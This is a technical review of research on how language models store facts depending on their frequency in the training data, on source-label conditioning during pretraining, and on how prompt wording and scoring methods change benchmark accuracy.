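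Take the biographies first. Suppose every fact makes up the same fraction p of the biography text. Storing one bit of a fact's answer saves one bit of loss each time that fact comes up, or p on average. If biographies make up a share r of the whole mixture, the saving is

value of a bit spent on facts = r · p

This value stays the same until the model has stored every fact, because no fact is more common than another.

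Web text behaves differently. The first bits store patterns that help almost everywhere, such as common words and grammar, and later bits store rarer ones. If the web loss follows the usual scaling law, C + A · M^(−α), its slope gives the saving from one more bit:

value of a bit spent on web text = (1 − r) · A · α · M^(−(α+1))

An ideal learner starts with web text and switches to facts when the two values are equal:

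r / (1 − r) = A · α / (p · M^(α+1))

A model stores no facts if it runs out of capacity before web text becomes a less valuable use of the next bit than facts. If it has capacity left at that point, every further bit goes to facts until it has learned them all, and then web text gets more. The number of stored facts jumps sharply because the value of web text declines gradually while the value of facts stays constant.

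When r is small, r / (1 − r) is almost equal to r, so the critical ratio is proportional to 1 / (p · M^(α+1)), a power law in model size. The exponent is greater than 1 because the saving per bit on web text falls faster than the model grows.

Suppose one more bit of model capacity would save 6 units of loss on biography text or 1 unit on web text. If biographies make up 10% of the corpus, using the bit for facts lowers the average loss by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, while using it for web text lowers it by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the bit is better used for web text. At 20%, the reductions are 1.2 and 0.8, so it is better used for facts. The two uses are equal when the biography share r satisfies 6r = 1 − r, which gives a critical share of one in seven. This threshold depends on model size, because each added bit saves less web loss in a larger model. For FineWeb-Edu, Gu and colleagues measured α, the exponent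 of the power law by which loss falls with model size, as about 0.283, so doubling the model's size divides the web saving per bit by 2^1.283, or about 2.4.

| Relative model size | Saving per bit on facts | Saving per bit on web text | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 14.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.41 | 6.4% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.052 | 0.9% |

This comparison does not depend on the total size of the fact collection, so a model can miss facts that it has ample room to store. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found that well-trained transformers can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. By that estimate, a model with 70 million parameters has room for about 140 million bits. The 320,000 biographies contain about 46 bits each, or 15 million in all, which would have filled roughly a tenth of that capacity.

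### How well the power law holds

To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, made some groups far more common than others, and mixed them into web text so that the biographies made up 1% of the total. For each model size, they checked the groups from most to least common until accuracy dropped below 80%. The frequency at that point decreased with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152, close to the predicted 1.283.

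The formula is less accurate for the main experiments. The 410-million-parameter model was about six times as large as the smaller one and had four times as many biographies to learn, so each fact was a quarter as common. Given the smaller model's threshold of 25–30%, the formula predicts a threshold of about 12–15% for the larger model, but the observed threshold was between 30% and 40%. One possible reason is that the theory describes a fully trained model, while at a 30% share the larger model was trained on each biography only about 75 times, compared with 300 for the smaller one. I would therefore rely on the formula for the direction and approximate steepness of the effect, but not for the threshold in a new setting.

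Results from released models are consistent with the same pattern. PopQA is a set of 14,000 questions about entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Gu and colleagues used monthly views of the matching Wikipedia pages to estimate how often the web mentions each fact, then looked for the popularity above which a model answers at least 60% of questions correctly. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell as model size increased, following a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales.

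They also fitted one line to 30 models and used it in reverse to estimate the size of some commercial models. The estimate for GPT-4 was 514 billion parameters, but the 95% interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion, so page views evidently allow only a loose estimate of size.

If the exponent is between 1.15 and 1.28, a model 100 times as large can learn facts that are 200 to 370 times as rare. A current frontier model should therefore know many facts that the models in these experiments missed, but still miss some that appear only a few times in its corpus. Real facts also vary in frequency and difficulty, so models learn them at different sizes. A model's overall score can therefore rise smoothly with size even if each fact is learned abruptly.

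If every fact in a reference work is below a small model's threshold, a trial run with that model shows no benefit from including the work, even if a larger model would learn most of it.

### Making each fact more common

Increasing the share of reference text, the simplest remedy, displaces other text. In the 410-million-parameter model, a 30% share of biographies lowered the average score on five general benchmarks by 2.1 points without teaching the model the biographies. Gu and colleagues therefore looked for ways to make each fact appear more often without increasing the share of reference text.

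They first tried discarding some of the biographies. If half the people go, those who remain appear twice as often. At a fixed share of 20%, the results for the 410-million-parameter model were as follows:

| Biographies kept | Accuracy on biographies | Change in general benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% | −0.6 points |
| 62.5% | 1.2% | −1.3 points |
| 56.25% | 39.8% | −1.1 points |
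| 50% | 37.5% | −1.0 points |
| 25% | 23.5% | −0.9 points |

Accuracy never exceeds the share of people kept, so these scores appear to count the discarded people too. If so, a model that saw only a quarter of the biographies learned about 94% of the facts in them. Keeping slightly more than 56% of people works best in this table, but it is risky because the gain almost disappears at 62.5%. A developer would have to find by experiment where the gain drops off.

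The other remedy is to state facts more briefly. The researchers took the opening paragraphs of 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies, each with ten paraphrases, and continued training an existing 410-million-parameter model. They added short records containing just a name, birth date and occupation, while keeping biography text at 10% of the mixture. A record takes far fewer tokens than a paragraph, so each fact can appear more often in the same share of the mixture.

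When the short records were 10% as long as the original biography text, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned about four times as many facts. At 30%, facts appeared three times as often and the model learned about 20 times as many. The model also learned about four times as many facts when half of the Wikipedia biographies were discarded. Its average score on general benchmarks was about 1.8 points below the starting model's with the short records and 1.6 points below without them.

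Both remedies have drawbacks that these accuracy scores do not measure. The model will not learn about people whose biographies are discarded. Short records help only with facts that someone has chosen in advance, and the test covered only birth dates. Reducing a paragraph about a physicist's work to three fields would lose most of its content.

### The cost of junk text

Earlier, Allen-Zhu and Li had measured how diluting useful text affects learning, using similar invented biographies and GPT-2-style models. They calculated how many bits of information about the useful biographies a model stored per parameter. When the corpus contained only these biographies, models stored about two bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times and about one bit after 100 times.

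They then trained models on a mix of one eighth useful biographies and seven eighths junk, measured in tokens. In the main version, the junk was biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that few of them appeared twice. The table compares the resulting capacity with that of a model trained on each useful fact 100 times without junk.

| Other seven eighths of the corpus | Exposures to each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
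|---|---|---|
| Biographies from a pool of 100 million people | 100 | as little as 1/20 |
| Same | 300 | about 1/3 |
| Same | 600 | about 1/1.5 |
| Same | 1,000 | about 1/1.3 |
| Same, with a tag on useful text | 100 | about 1/2 |
| Same, with a tag on useful text | 300 | no loss |
| Biographies of the same 1,000 people, repeated | 100 | no loss |

These models were trained on each useful fact at least as often as the comparison model, so a shortage of useful text did not cause the loss. At the same number of exposures, the model trained with random junk stored up to 20 times less than the comparison model.

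More training recovered much of this loss, whereas it barely helped Gu and colleagues' models at low ratios. The type of competing text may explain the difference. Web text contains patterns worth storing, so it can keep taking up capacity. Storing a random fact that appears once or twice in the whole run barely improves the model's predictions, so the knapsack argument predicts that the model will eventually store the useful facts instead, and that the random ones mainly slow learning. The 1,000 repeated people also need little capacity, about 50,000 bits for all their facts. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither group tested it directly.

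The tag was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. Nothing in the training data explicitly identified the token as a marker of useful text, yet at 100 exposures it reduced the loss in capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. The knapsack argument does not explain this improvement, since a tag does not change how often each fact appears. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that models can detect which sources are rich in knowledge and learn from them first. They proposed putting site names in front of web documents to get the same benefit.

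### Facts a model has stored but cannot use

A model can also memorise a fact without being able to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li test for this by training a model on biographies, fine-tuning it on questions about half of the people, and then asking it about the other half. When the biographies expressed each fact in varied ways, the models could answer questions about most of the facts they had memorised. But their earlier work found that if each biography always appears as the same sentences in the same order, a model can complete those sentences and still answer almost none of the questions. So repeating a document many times is a poor substitute for stating its facts in different ways.

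### Documents that contradict each other

The facts in these experiments are always consistent, but real corpora contain old figures, mistakes and disputed claims. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) investigated what happens inside a model that has learned two incompatible versions of a fact. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half of them, they added a second biography that differed only in the university or the employer. They then continued training four existing models on this text: Llama-3.2-1B, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B. For comparison, they trained a "clean" copy of each model on the same biographies without the contradictory versions.

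When asked about the people with two biographies, each model gave the second version about half the time. The source-mixture formula predicts this rate when two sources are equally common and the prompt fits both. Style may also affect which version a model gives. Pham and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models favoured the version of a fact found in formal, well-spelled text.

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate what it would answer if it stopped at a given layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the conflicted and clean models became more certain at the same pace until layer 40. After that, the clean model kept moving towards a single answer, while the conflicted model became less certain again. The other three models also showed the conflict only in their last few layers.

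Pham and colleagues then tried to change the answer from the second version to the first. In one method, they copied the activity of a single layer from the clean model into the conflicted one. In another, called JUICE, they amplified the output of the attention heads (the parts that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to the first version. They tried both methods on the invented people and on real subjects from DynamicQA, a data set of real questions with alternative answers. The table gives the share of answers that changed as intended.

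| Model | One layer, invented facts | One layer, real subjects | Amplified heads, invented facts | Amplified heads, real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

Both methods were less effective on real subjects. Fewer heads supported only one of the two answers for these subjects, probably because the models' original training data already contained both answers in uncontrolled proportions. Pham and colleagues also found little sign of a common set of heads that settles conflicts in general. They think a model stores the competing facts separately and the prompt determines which one produces the stronger signal.

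Amplification worked, which shows that a model can still hold the correct fact when it gives the wrong one. But it has limited use as a repair because someone must already know which answer is right. The invented conflicts also came from a short period of further training, so the network may store them differently from contradictions learned over trillions of tokens.

### Source labels on real corpora

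Allen-Zhu and Li's proposal to label documents by site was soon tested on real text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called MeCo in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, MeCo puts the name of the source website before each document. The model can use the name to predict the document, but the loss counts only the document's own tokens. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, MeCo removes the names so that the model learns to work without them.

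A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without labels. Without labels, the model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so labelling reduced the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues also found gains at 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and on three web corpora.

The main result is a one-point difference between single training runs. With 1,000 questions per benchmark, each average has a standard error of nearly half a point from chance alone. The repeated gains across model sizes and corpora are more convincing than any single gain. The labelled model's loss on held-out text was no lower than the unlabelled model's, so whatever the labels improved did not show up as better prediction in general.

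Without the cooldown, a model that had labels throughout training averaged only 50.3% when tested without labels. Mixing 10% unlabelled documents into the whole run raised the average to 56.4%, nearly as high as with a separate cooldown.

Labels also let a user choose which kind of source the model should imitate. On a commonsense test with no solved examples, the MeCo model scored 54.7% without a label, 60.9% with the name of a trivia site in front of the questions, and 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The questions and the model's knowledge were the same each time. Putting the name of Wikipedia's site first also made the model less likely to produce toxic text.

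In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu to compare different document labels: full web addresses, scores for educational quality, and categories for topic and format. Nine tenths of the documents had labels, and the unlabelled ones were spread evenly through training. They tested each model without labels, both with the question alone and with five solved examples before it.

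| Label in training | Average, question alone | Average, with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Web address | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| Quality score | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Topic and format | 46.3% | 46.7% |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8% | 46.1% |
| MeCo's method | 46.2% | 46.7% |

With five examples in the prompt, the model trained with web addresses matched the unlabelled model's final average after only 60 billion tokens, but it had almost no advantage when the prompt contained only the question. Training with quality scores or topics didn't help, and adding quality scores to the web addresses removed the addresses' benefit.

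Fan and colleagues also report that the training loss fell faster with web addresses. This is weaker evidence of better learning, because an address reveals part of a document's content. A recipe site's address can make a page easier to predict, even if the model has learned nothing more about cooking.

### Do topics work as labels?

The two studies found different effects from topic labels. Gao and colleagues had a language model write a two- or three-word topic for each document, such as "technology leader biography". These labels gave an average of 56.6%, almost the same as the 56.7% from site names. Fan and colleagues found no benefit from topic and format labels.

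One difference is how finely the labels divide the corpus. Fan and colleagues had 24 topics and 24 formats, or 576 combinations at most, whereas free-form topics can separate far more groups. Another of Gao and colleagues' results also suggests that finer labels help. When they replaced each site name with a meaningless code, the average stayed at 56.7%, so the labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together. When they kept only the last part of the name, such as "org", which groups very different sites together, the average dropped to 56.2%.

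Coarse labels would also explain why quality scores, which have only a few levels, do little on their own, but not why adding those scores to web addresses makes results worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that the two labels give conflicting information about how to group documents. They also could not reproduce MeCo's gain, though they note that they used a different corpus, model and testing program. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the differences are all a point or less. A direct test would use the same corpus and model for both kinds of topic label, with several runs of each.

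Web addresses also require no extra computation where the corpus already includes them, as most web corpora do. Generating the detailed topics took about 1,500 hours of GPU time, roughly as much as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

### Labels and short prompts

A label can also make a model worse at something it will need later. In a 2025 study discussed by Fan and colleagues, Higuchi and colleagues tested this with context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building sequences by replacing one symbol with others. Because researchers write the rules, they know which hidden choices produced each sequence and can put those choices in a label. The labels improved performance when the prompt was long enough to reveal the hidden choices, but could worsen it when the prompt was short.

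The source-mixture formula, in which a model estimates where a prompt comes from before continuing it, suggests that a model can miss facts when it fails to identify the source. Training with source labels gives the model plenty of practice at continuing text from a known source, but much less at identifying the source. If a user then types a short, unlabeled question, the model has to identify the source from a few words, which it has seldom had to do. A longer prompt makes the source easier to identify, so the model can use what it has learned about each source.

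Fan and colleagues' results fit part of this account, since web addresses helped only when the prompt included five examples. But they did not find the harm. When the prompt contained only a question, their model did as well as the one trained without labels, perhaps because 10% of its training documents were unlabelled and gave it enough practice without them. Gao and colleagues' main results also come from prompts with five examples, so the one-third reduction in training data they report may not carry over to the short questions that many people ask.

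A suitable label before the question can make up for a short prompt. In Fan and colleagues' tests with five examples, a matching web address raised the average from 47.8% to 48.3%, and matching topic and format labels raised it from 46.7% to 47.5%. Topic labels helped direct the model's answers even though they had not helped it learn. Ordinary users do not type such labels, so a developer would have to add them automatically and choose the right one for each question.

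## How much does the wording of a prompt change accuracy?

The site names that raised accuracy in Gao and colleagues' tests carry some information about the kind of answer to expect. Researchers have measured larger changes in accuracy from edits that carry no such information, like a different punctuation mark. Much of this effect disappears when they grade the answers more carefully, but a model's answers to individual questions still change more often than its average score suggests.

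### An early result: gaps of up to 76 points

A prompt template is the fixed wording and layout into which researchers insert each test question. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much accuracy depends on the template's formatting. Their method, FormatSpread, treats a template such as "Passage: … || Answer: …" as a series of fields, each with a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for the text. A hand-written grammar lists common alternatives for each part. These include capitalizing a descriptor, changing a separator, or labeling the answer options with Roman numerals instead of letters, but the descriptor's words never change.

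Testing every format on every question would cost too much, so FormatSpread looks only for the extremes:

1. Draw a random set of formats that the grammar counts as equivalent to the task's original format.
2. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its true accuracy.
3. Draw one value from each distribution, test the format with the highest value on a small batch of new questions, and update its distribution with the results.
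4. Repeat until half the budget of test questions is gone. Then spend the other half in the same way on the format with the lowest value.
5. Report the spread, which is the best format's accuracy minus the worst format's.

This search technique, known as Thompson sampling, uses few questions on formats in the middle of the range.

Sclar and colleagues tested ten prompt formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They kept the solved examples in the prompt and their order the same throughout. The models were LLaMA-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The largest spread in accuracy between formats was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B, which is the figure later papers quote. The median was 7.5 points. For a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4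 points and a maximum of 56.

Testing more prompt formats can widen the spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats, but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues therefore describe their results from ten formats as lower bounds.

Formatting also affected which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, switching to another format reversed the lead by at least two points 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so no single template gives a fair comparison.

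### One character between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the separator between solved examples in a test prompt, trying 29 punctuation marks and symbols as well as the line break. They tested four instruction-tuned open models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (which covers many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. They also tested GPT-4o on MMLU. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst separators, in percentage points.

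| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | – | – |

The effect of a prompt's wording on accuracy varies greatly between benchmarks, even for the same model. A few characters can also account for most of the difference between the highest and lowest scores. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with a question mark between the examples and 48.9% with a colon, but it scored between 61.0% and 78.6% with each of the other 28 separators.

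In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results for the three smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B led with 25 of the 30 separator characters and Gemma-2-9B with the other five when all three models used the same separator. Llama-3.1-8B could come first only if the other two models used a less favourable separator. These results support a weaker claim than Su and colleagues' conclusion that changing the separator can put any model in the lead.

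Telling the model which separator to expect raised average accuracy but did not reliably reduce the spread. An extra line naming the separator raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA from 29.9% to 57.8%, but its spread grew from 29 to 46 points. For Llama-3.1-70B, the same line cut the spread on that benchmark from 40 to 18 points.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

Many of these tests use likelihood scoring, in which researchers count the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, without having it write an answer. This method can misjudge the model when the template changes the form of the expected reply. If a prompt asks for "I have chosen option B", a scorer that checks only whether "B" is a likely next token may mark the model wrong even though it would have written the correct sentence.

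Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such scoring produces much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. Four were open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared conventional scoring with a method in which the tested model wrote an answer and another language model judged whether it matched the correct one.

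The difference was dramatic for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 28 points with likelihood scoring and half a point with the judge. The order of the models also became more stable. To measure this, Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of templates. A value of 1 means that the order never changes. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. The results for the four open models were:

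| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The most quoted improvement, from 0.30 to 0.92, is also the largest. On GPQA Diamond, the ranking still depended heavily on the template.

Two further results support the scoring explanation. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional scorer could recognise different ways of writing the same expression, and both scoring methods gave a rank correlation of 0.96 across all seven models. Using the judge also cut the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised its average accuracy from 37% to 56%, so better models cannot be the whole reason for the stability that Hua and colleagues found.

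However, the comparison changes two things at once. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the judge method lets the model write its answer and also marks that answer more flexibly. The results show that the accuracy of written answers can be stable, but not how much each change contributes to that stability.

The same objection applies to the separator experiments. Su and colleagues scored the open models using their probabilities. GPT-4o does not give access to these, so they extracted its answers with a text-matching rule. Their first rule extracted answers incorrectly, and they had to write another. Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors with the question mark may therefore be correct answers that the new rule also missed.

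Two models appear in both studies, and both averaged much lower on ARC-Challenge in the separator tests. Gemma-2-9B averaged 61% across the separators and 90% across Hua and colleagues' templates, where a judge scored the answers. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44% and 83%. The prompts and the scoring both differed, so this comparison does not isolate the cause, but the separator tests clearly missed much of what these models could do.

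An appendix to the separator study shows that accuracy does not always vary widely with the choice of separator, even in a small model. After ordinary instruction tuning on a public data set, Llama-3.2-3B scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU across all 30 separators. Su and colleagues do not report the model's spread before this tuning, so it is unclear whether the tuning made its scores stable.

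Likelihood scoring can also understate how sensitive a model is to its prompt. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, points out that the correct option can stay slightly ahead of its rivals while the text the model would actually write changes a great deal. Sclar and colleagues likewise found even larger spreads when they required the start of the written answer to match the expected text exactly.

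The appropriate method depends on whether a person or a program uses the answer. A person can understand a correct answer in an unexpected form, so a flexible judge better reflects that person's experience. A program that accepts only a single letter can't use the same answer, so the answer should count as an error in that setting.

### Stable averages can hide changing answers

Average accuracy can stay constant while the model gets different questions right. Suppose templates A and B each get 80 of 100 questions right. How many results change between them depends on how far their errors overlap:

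| Wrong under both | Wrong only under A | Wrong only under B | Questions whose result changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

All four rows have the same average and a spread of zero. The third row is what we would expect if errors under the two templates were unrelated. In the last row, the wording determines whether the model is right on 40 questions, but comparing average scores would show no sensitivity to wording.

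Hua and colleagues' own human labels show this happens in practice. They sampled 50 questions from each benchmark, collected one model's answers under all 12 templates, and had three students mark them. The table gives the share of questions on which the answers were all correct or all incorrect.

| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
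| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2-9B | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2-9B | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Gemma-2-9B's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed across templates, but its result on 7 of the 50 questions changed under at least one template. On GPQA Diamond, its result changed on 24 of 50. Hua and colleagues take the 73% of questions with stable results as evidence that templates barely affect correctness, but that leaves more than a quarter of the questions without a stable result.

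That figure sets a strict standard, since a single odd result among 12 makes a question count as unstable. For a user who might have typed one wording or another, the chance that two particular templates give different results is more informative. We can estimate it from Fleiss' kappa, the measure of agreement that Hua and colleagues also report:

κ = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p))

Here D is the average share of questions on which two templates give different results, and p is overall accuracy. The denominator is the disagreement expected by chance, which is at most one half. Overall, κ was 0.81, so switching between two reasonable templates changed the result on at most about 9% of questions on average. For GPQA Diamond, which has the hardest science questions, κ was 0.67, so the limit is about 16%.

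These estimates come from small samples and one model per benchmark. The MATH templates also differed in their solved examples as well as their wording. A model that gets a question wrong under every template counts as perfectly consistent, so Sadrieh also reports a measure restricted to questions that a model answers correctly under at least one template.

Sadrieh asked how much of the variation comes from templates that are better or worse in general, and how much from particular combinations of template and question. He fine-tuned four base models, Llama and Qwen3 versions of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 11 data sets that they had not trained on. Each data set had between 5 and 15 human-written templates. His measure compares two gaps:

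interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between template averages) / (average gap on each question)

The first gap is the difference between the best and worst templates' average scores on a data set. Sadrieh calculates the second by taking the difference between the highest and lowest scores on each question, then averaging those differences. In the example, where two templates both score 80 but miss entirely different questions, the fraction is 1 − 0/40, or 100%. If template B instead scored 60, by missing everything that A misses plus 20 more questions, A would simply be the better template and the fraction would be 1 − 20/20, or zero.

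Across data sets and models, comparing the best and worst templates missed an average of 54% of the variation on individual questions. This share exceeded 70% on tests of whether one sentence follows from another and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did poorly on nearly every question.

Sadrieh's 54% is a ratio of gaps, not a share of variance, though he describes it as a share of variability. The gap on each question also tends to grow with the number of templates. His main score measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can score lower. Some of the variation may therefore come from the same kind of scoring problem that Hua and colleagues identified. The human labels do not have this weakness, and they also show results changing on individual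 questions while averages stay nearly constant.

### Are larger and better-trained models less sensitive?

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models, covering 50 open models from families including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. It examines changes inside the network as well as in the answer, across five templates that differ in minor details such as capital letters and separators.

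Their method hides different combinations of words in a question and records v, the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer. The interaction of two words is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not explain:

I = v(both words) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

The same idea extends to larger groups of words. Qin and colleagues then compare each strong interaction's scaled values, a and b, under two templates. The change is |a − b| divided by the average of |a| and |b|, and it ranges from 0, when nothing changes, to 2, when the interaction reverses sign. A model's sensitivity score is this change averaged over interactions, questions and pairs of templates.

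One of the paper's examples asks which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template moved the model's choice from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61 (a change score of 0.03), while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06 (a change score of 2).

Sensitivity scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Larger models were generally less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series, and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base versions. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, were more sensitive than ordinary models. Adding solved examples to the prompt also reduced sensitivity, and the first example usually helped most.

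These scores cannot be converted into points of accuracy. In the cases that Qin and colleagues examined closely, 60–80% of the strong interactions changed considerably even when the answer stayed the same. However, models with lower scores tended to give more consistent answers across templates, so the measure is somewhat related to what users see.

Qin and colleagues find that sensitivity falls with size, though even their least sensitive model showed substantial internal changes. The earlier experiments seem to conflict with this finding. Sclar and colleagues still found large spreads at 70 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-70B had a larger spread than the 8-billion-parameter version on CommonsenseQA. Sadrieh cites a 2024 study in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 13.3 to 15.6 points, between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat. But sensitivity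 can fall and still leave large spreads, and scoring may have hidden an improvement in the larger model in some of the accuracy results. The evidence supports a modest benefit from size but doesn't show that scale solves the problem.

None of these studies tested a frontier model released in 2026. Their newest models include GPT-4.1-mini and the Qwen3 family, both from 2025, so the measured effects may not carry over to current systems. Wording also has less room to change a strong model's accuracy on an easy test. If two templates both score 98%, their results can differ on at most 4 questions in 100, compared with 40 if both score 80%. A small difference between templates on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that accuracy will be stable on harder questions, where the model makes more errors.

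Small differences can still decide a ranking when the leading models have similar scores. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that prompt choice may shift scores by as much as the gap between such models. They cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

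## Why does a change that keeps the meaning change the answer?

Researchers explain prompt sensitivity in two broad ways. Some trace it to the training corpus, where certain phrasings are more common than others or tend to appear with particular subjects. Others describe how a change of wording alters the network's internal computation, regardless of what caused the network to work that way.

### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

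Sentences about the same subject often share a structure. A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that occurs frequently in a corpus. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If most geography questions in the corpus have this template, a model may learn to answer any prompt that has it with a country, whatever the words mean. This link is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but not in general.

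Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, built these links into a training set to test whether models learn them. They took pairs of related names, such as Paris and France, from a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. The pairs covered 17 relations, including country, genre and occupation. The researchers gave each relation its own syntactic template and turned it into a deliberately vague sentence, such as "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France" for the country relation. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples, then gave the models the start of a sentence and checked whether they supplied the expected second name.

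The test used five versions of each sentence. Four kept the sequence of parts of speech and changed at most the words, while the fifth, a paraphrase, also changed the structure. The researchers also tested each pair of names in sentences written for a different relation. For example, a pair from the country relation might appear in the genre sentence "Paris — in the most straightforward terms — evidently shares an established relationship with". The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Instruct model.

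| Version | Wording for the country relation | Relation's own template | Another relation's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.13 | 0.24 |
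| Paraphrase | a fundamental association exists between | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Using another relation's template cut the largest model's accuracy by more than half, even though the model had seen that template in training. Accuracy fell similarly in the smaller models, from 0.93 to 0.42 at 1 billion parameters and from 0.92 to 0.51 at 7 billion. Larger models did do better on paraphrases of a relation's own sentence, scoring 0.53, 0.75 and 0.84 from smallest to largest.

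Shaib and colleagues conclude from the antonym score that syntax can override meaning. The sample wording makes this less convincing because its two negatives roughly cancel out. Something that lacks a detachment is attached, so "France" is still a sensible way to finish the sentence.

Syntax alone does not easily explain why accuracy falls to 0.13 on the disfluent prompts, since they have the same sequence of parts of speech as the original. In the examples above, the antonym version keeps the original's "is", "to", "a" and "with", while the disfluent version keeps only "to". The model may therefore rely on both sentence structure and these function words.

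The vague sentences also affect how to interpret the drop between templates. The phrase "shares an established relationship with" doesn't specify whether the answer should be a country or a genre, so the template is the main clue. When the researchers put Catalonia into the sentence for "instance of", the 7-billion-parameter model answered "province" instead of the expected "Spain", which was reasonable given the question that the template had come to represent.

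The source-mixture formula predicts this behavior. Each template appeared with only one relation in fine-tuning, so an ideal predictor would infer the prompt's relation from the template alone. The experiment shows that training can make sentence structure a strong cue, but not that a model would follow this cue when the prompt clearly states the question.

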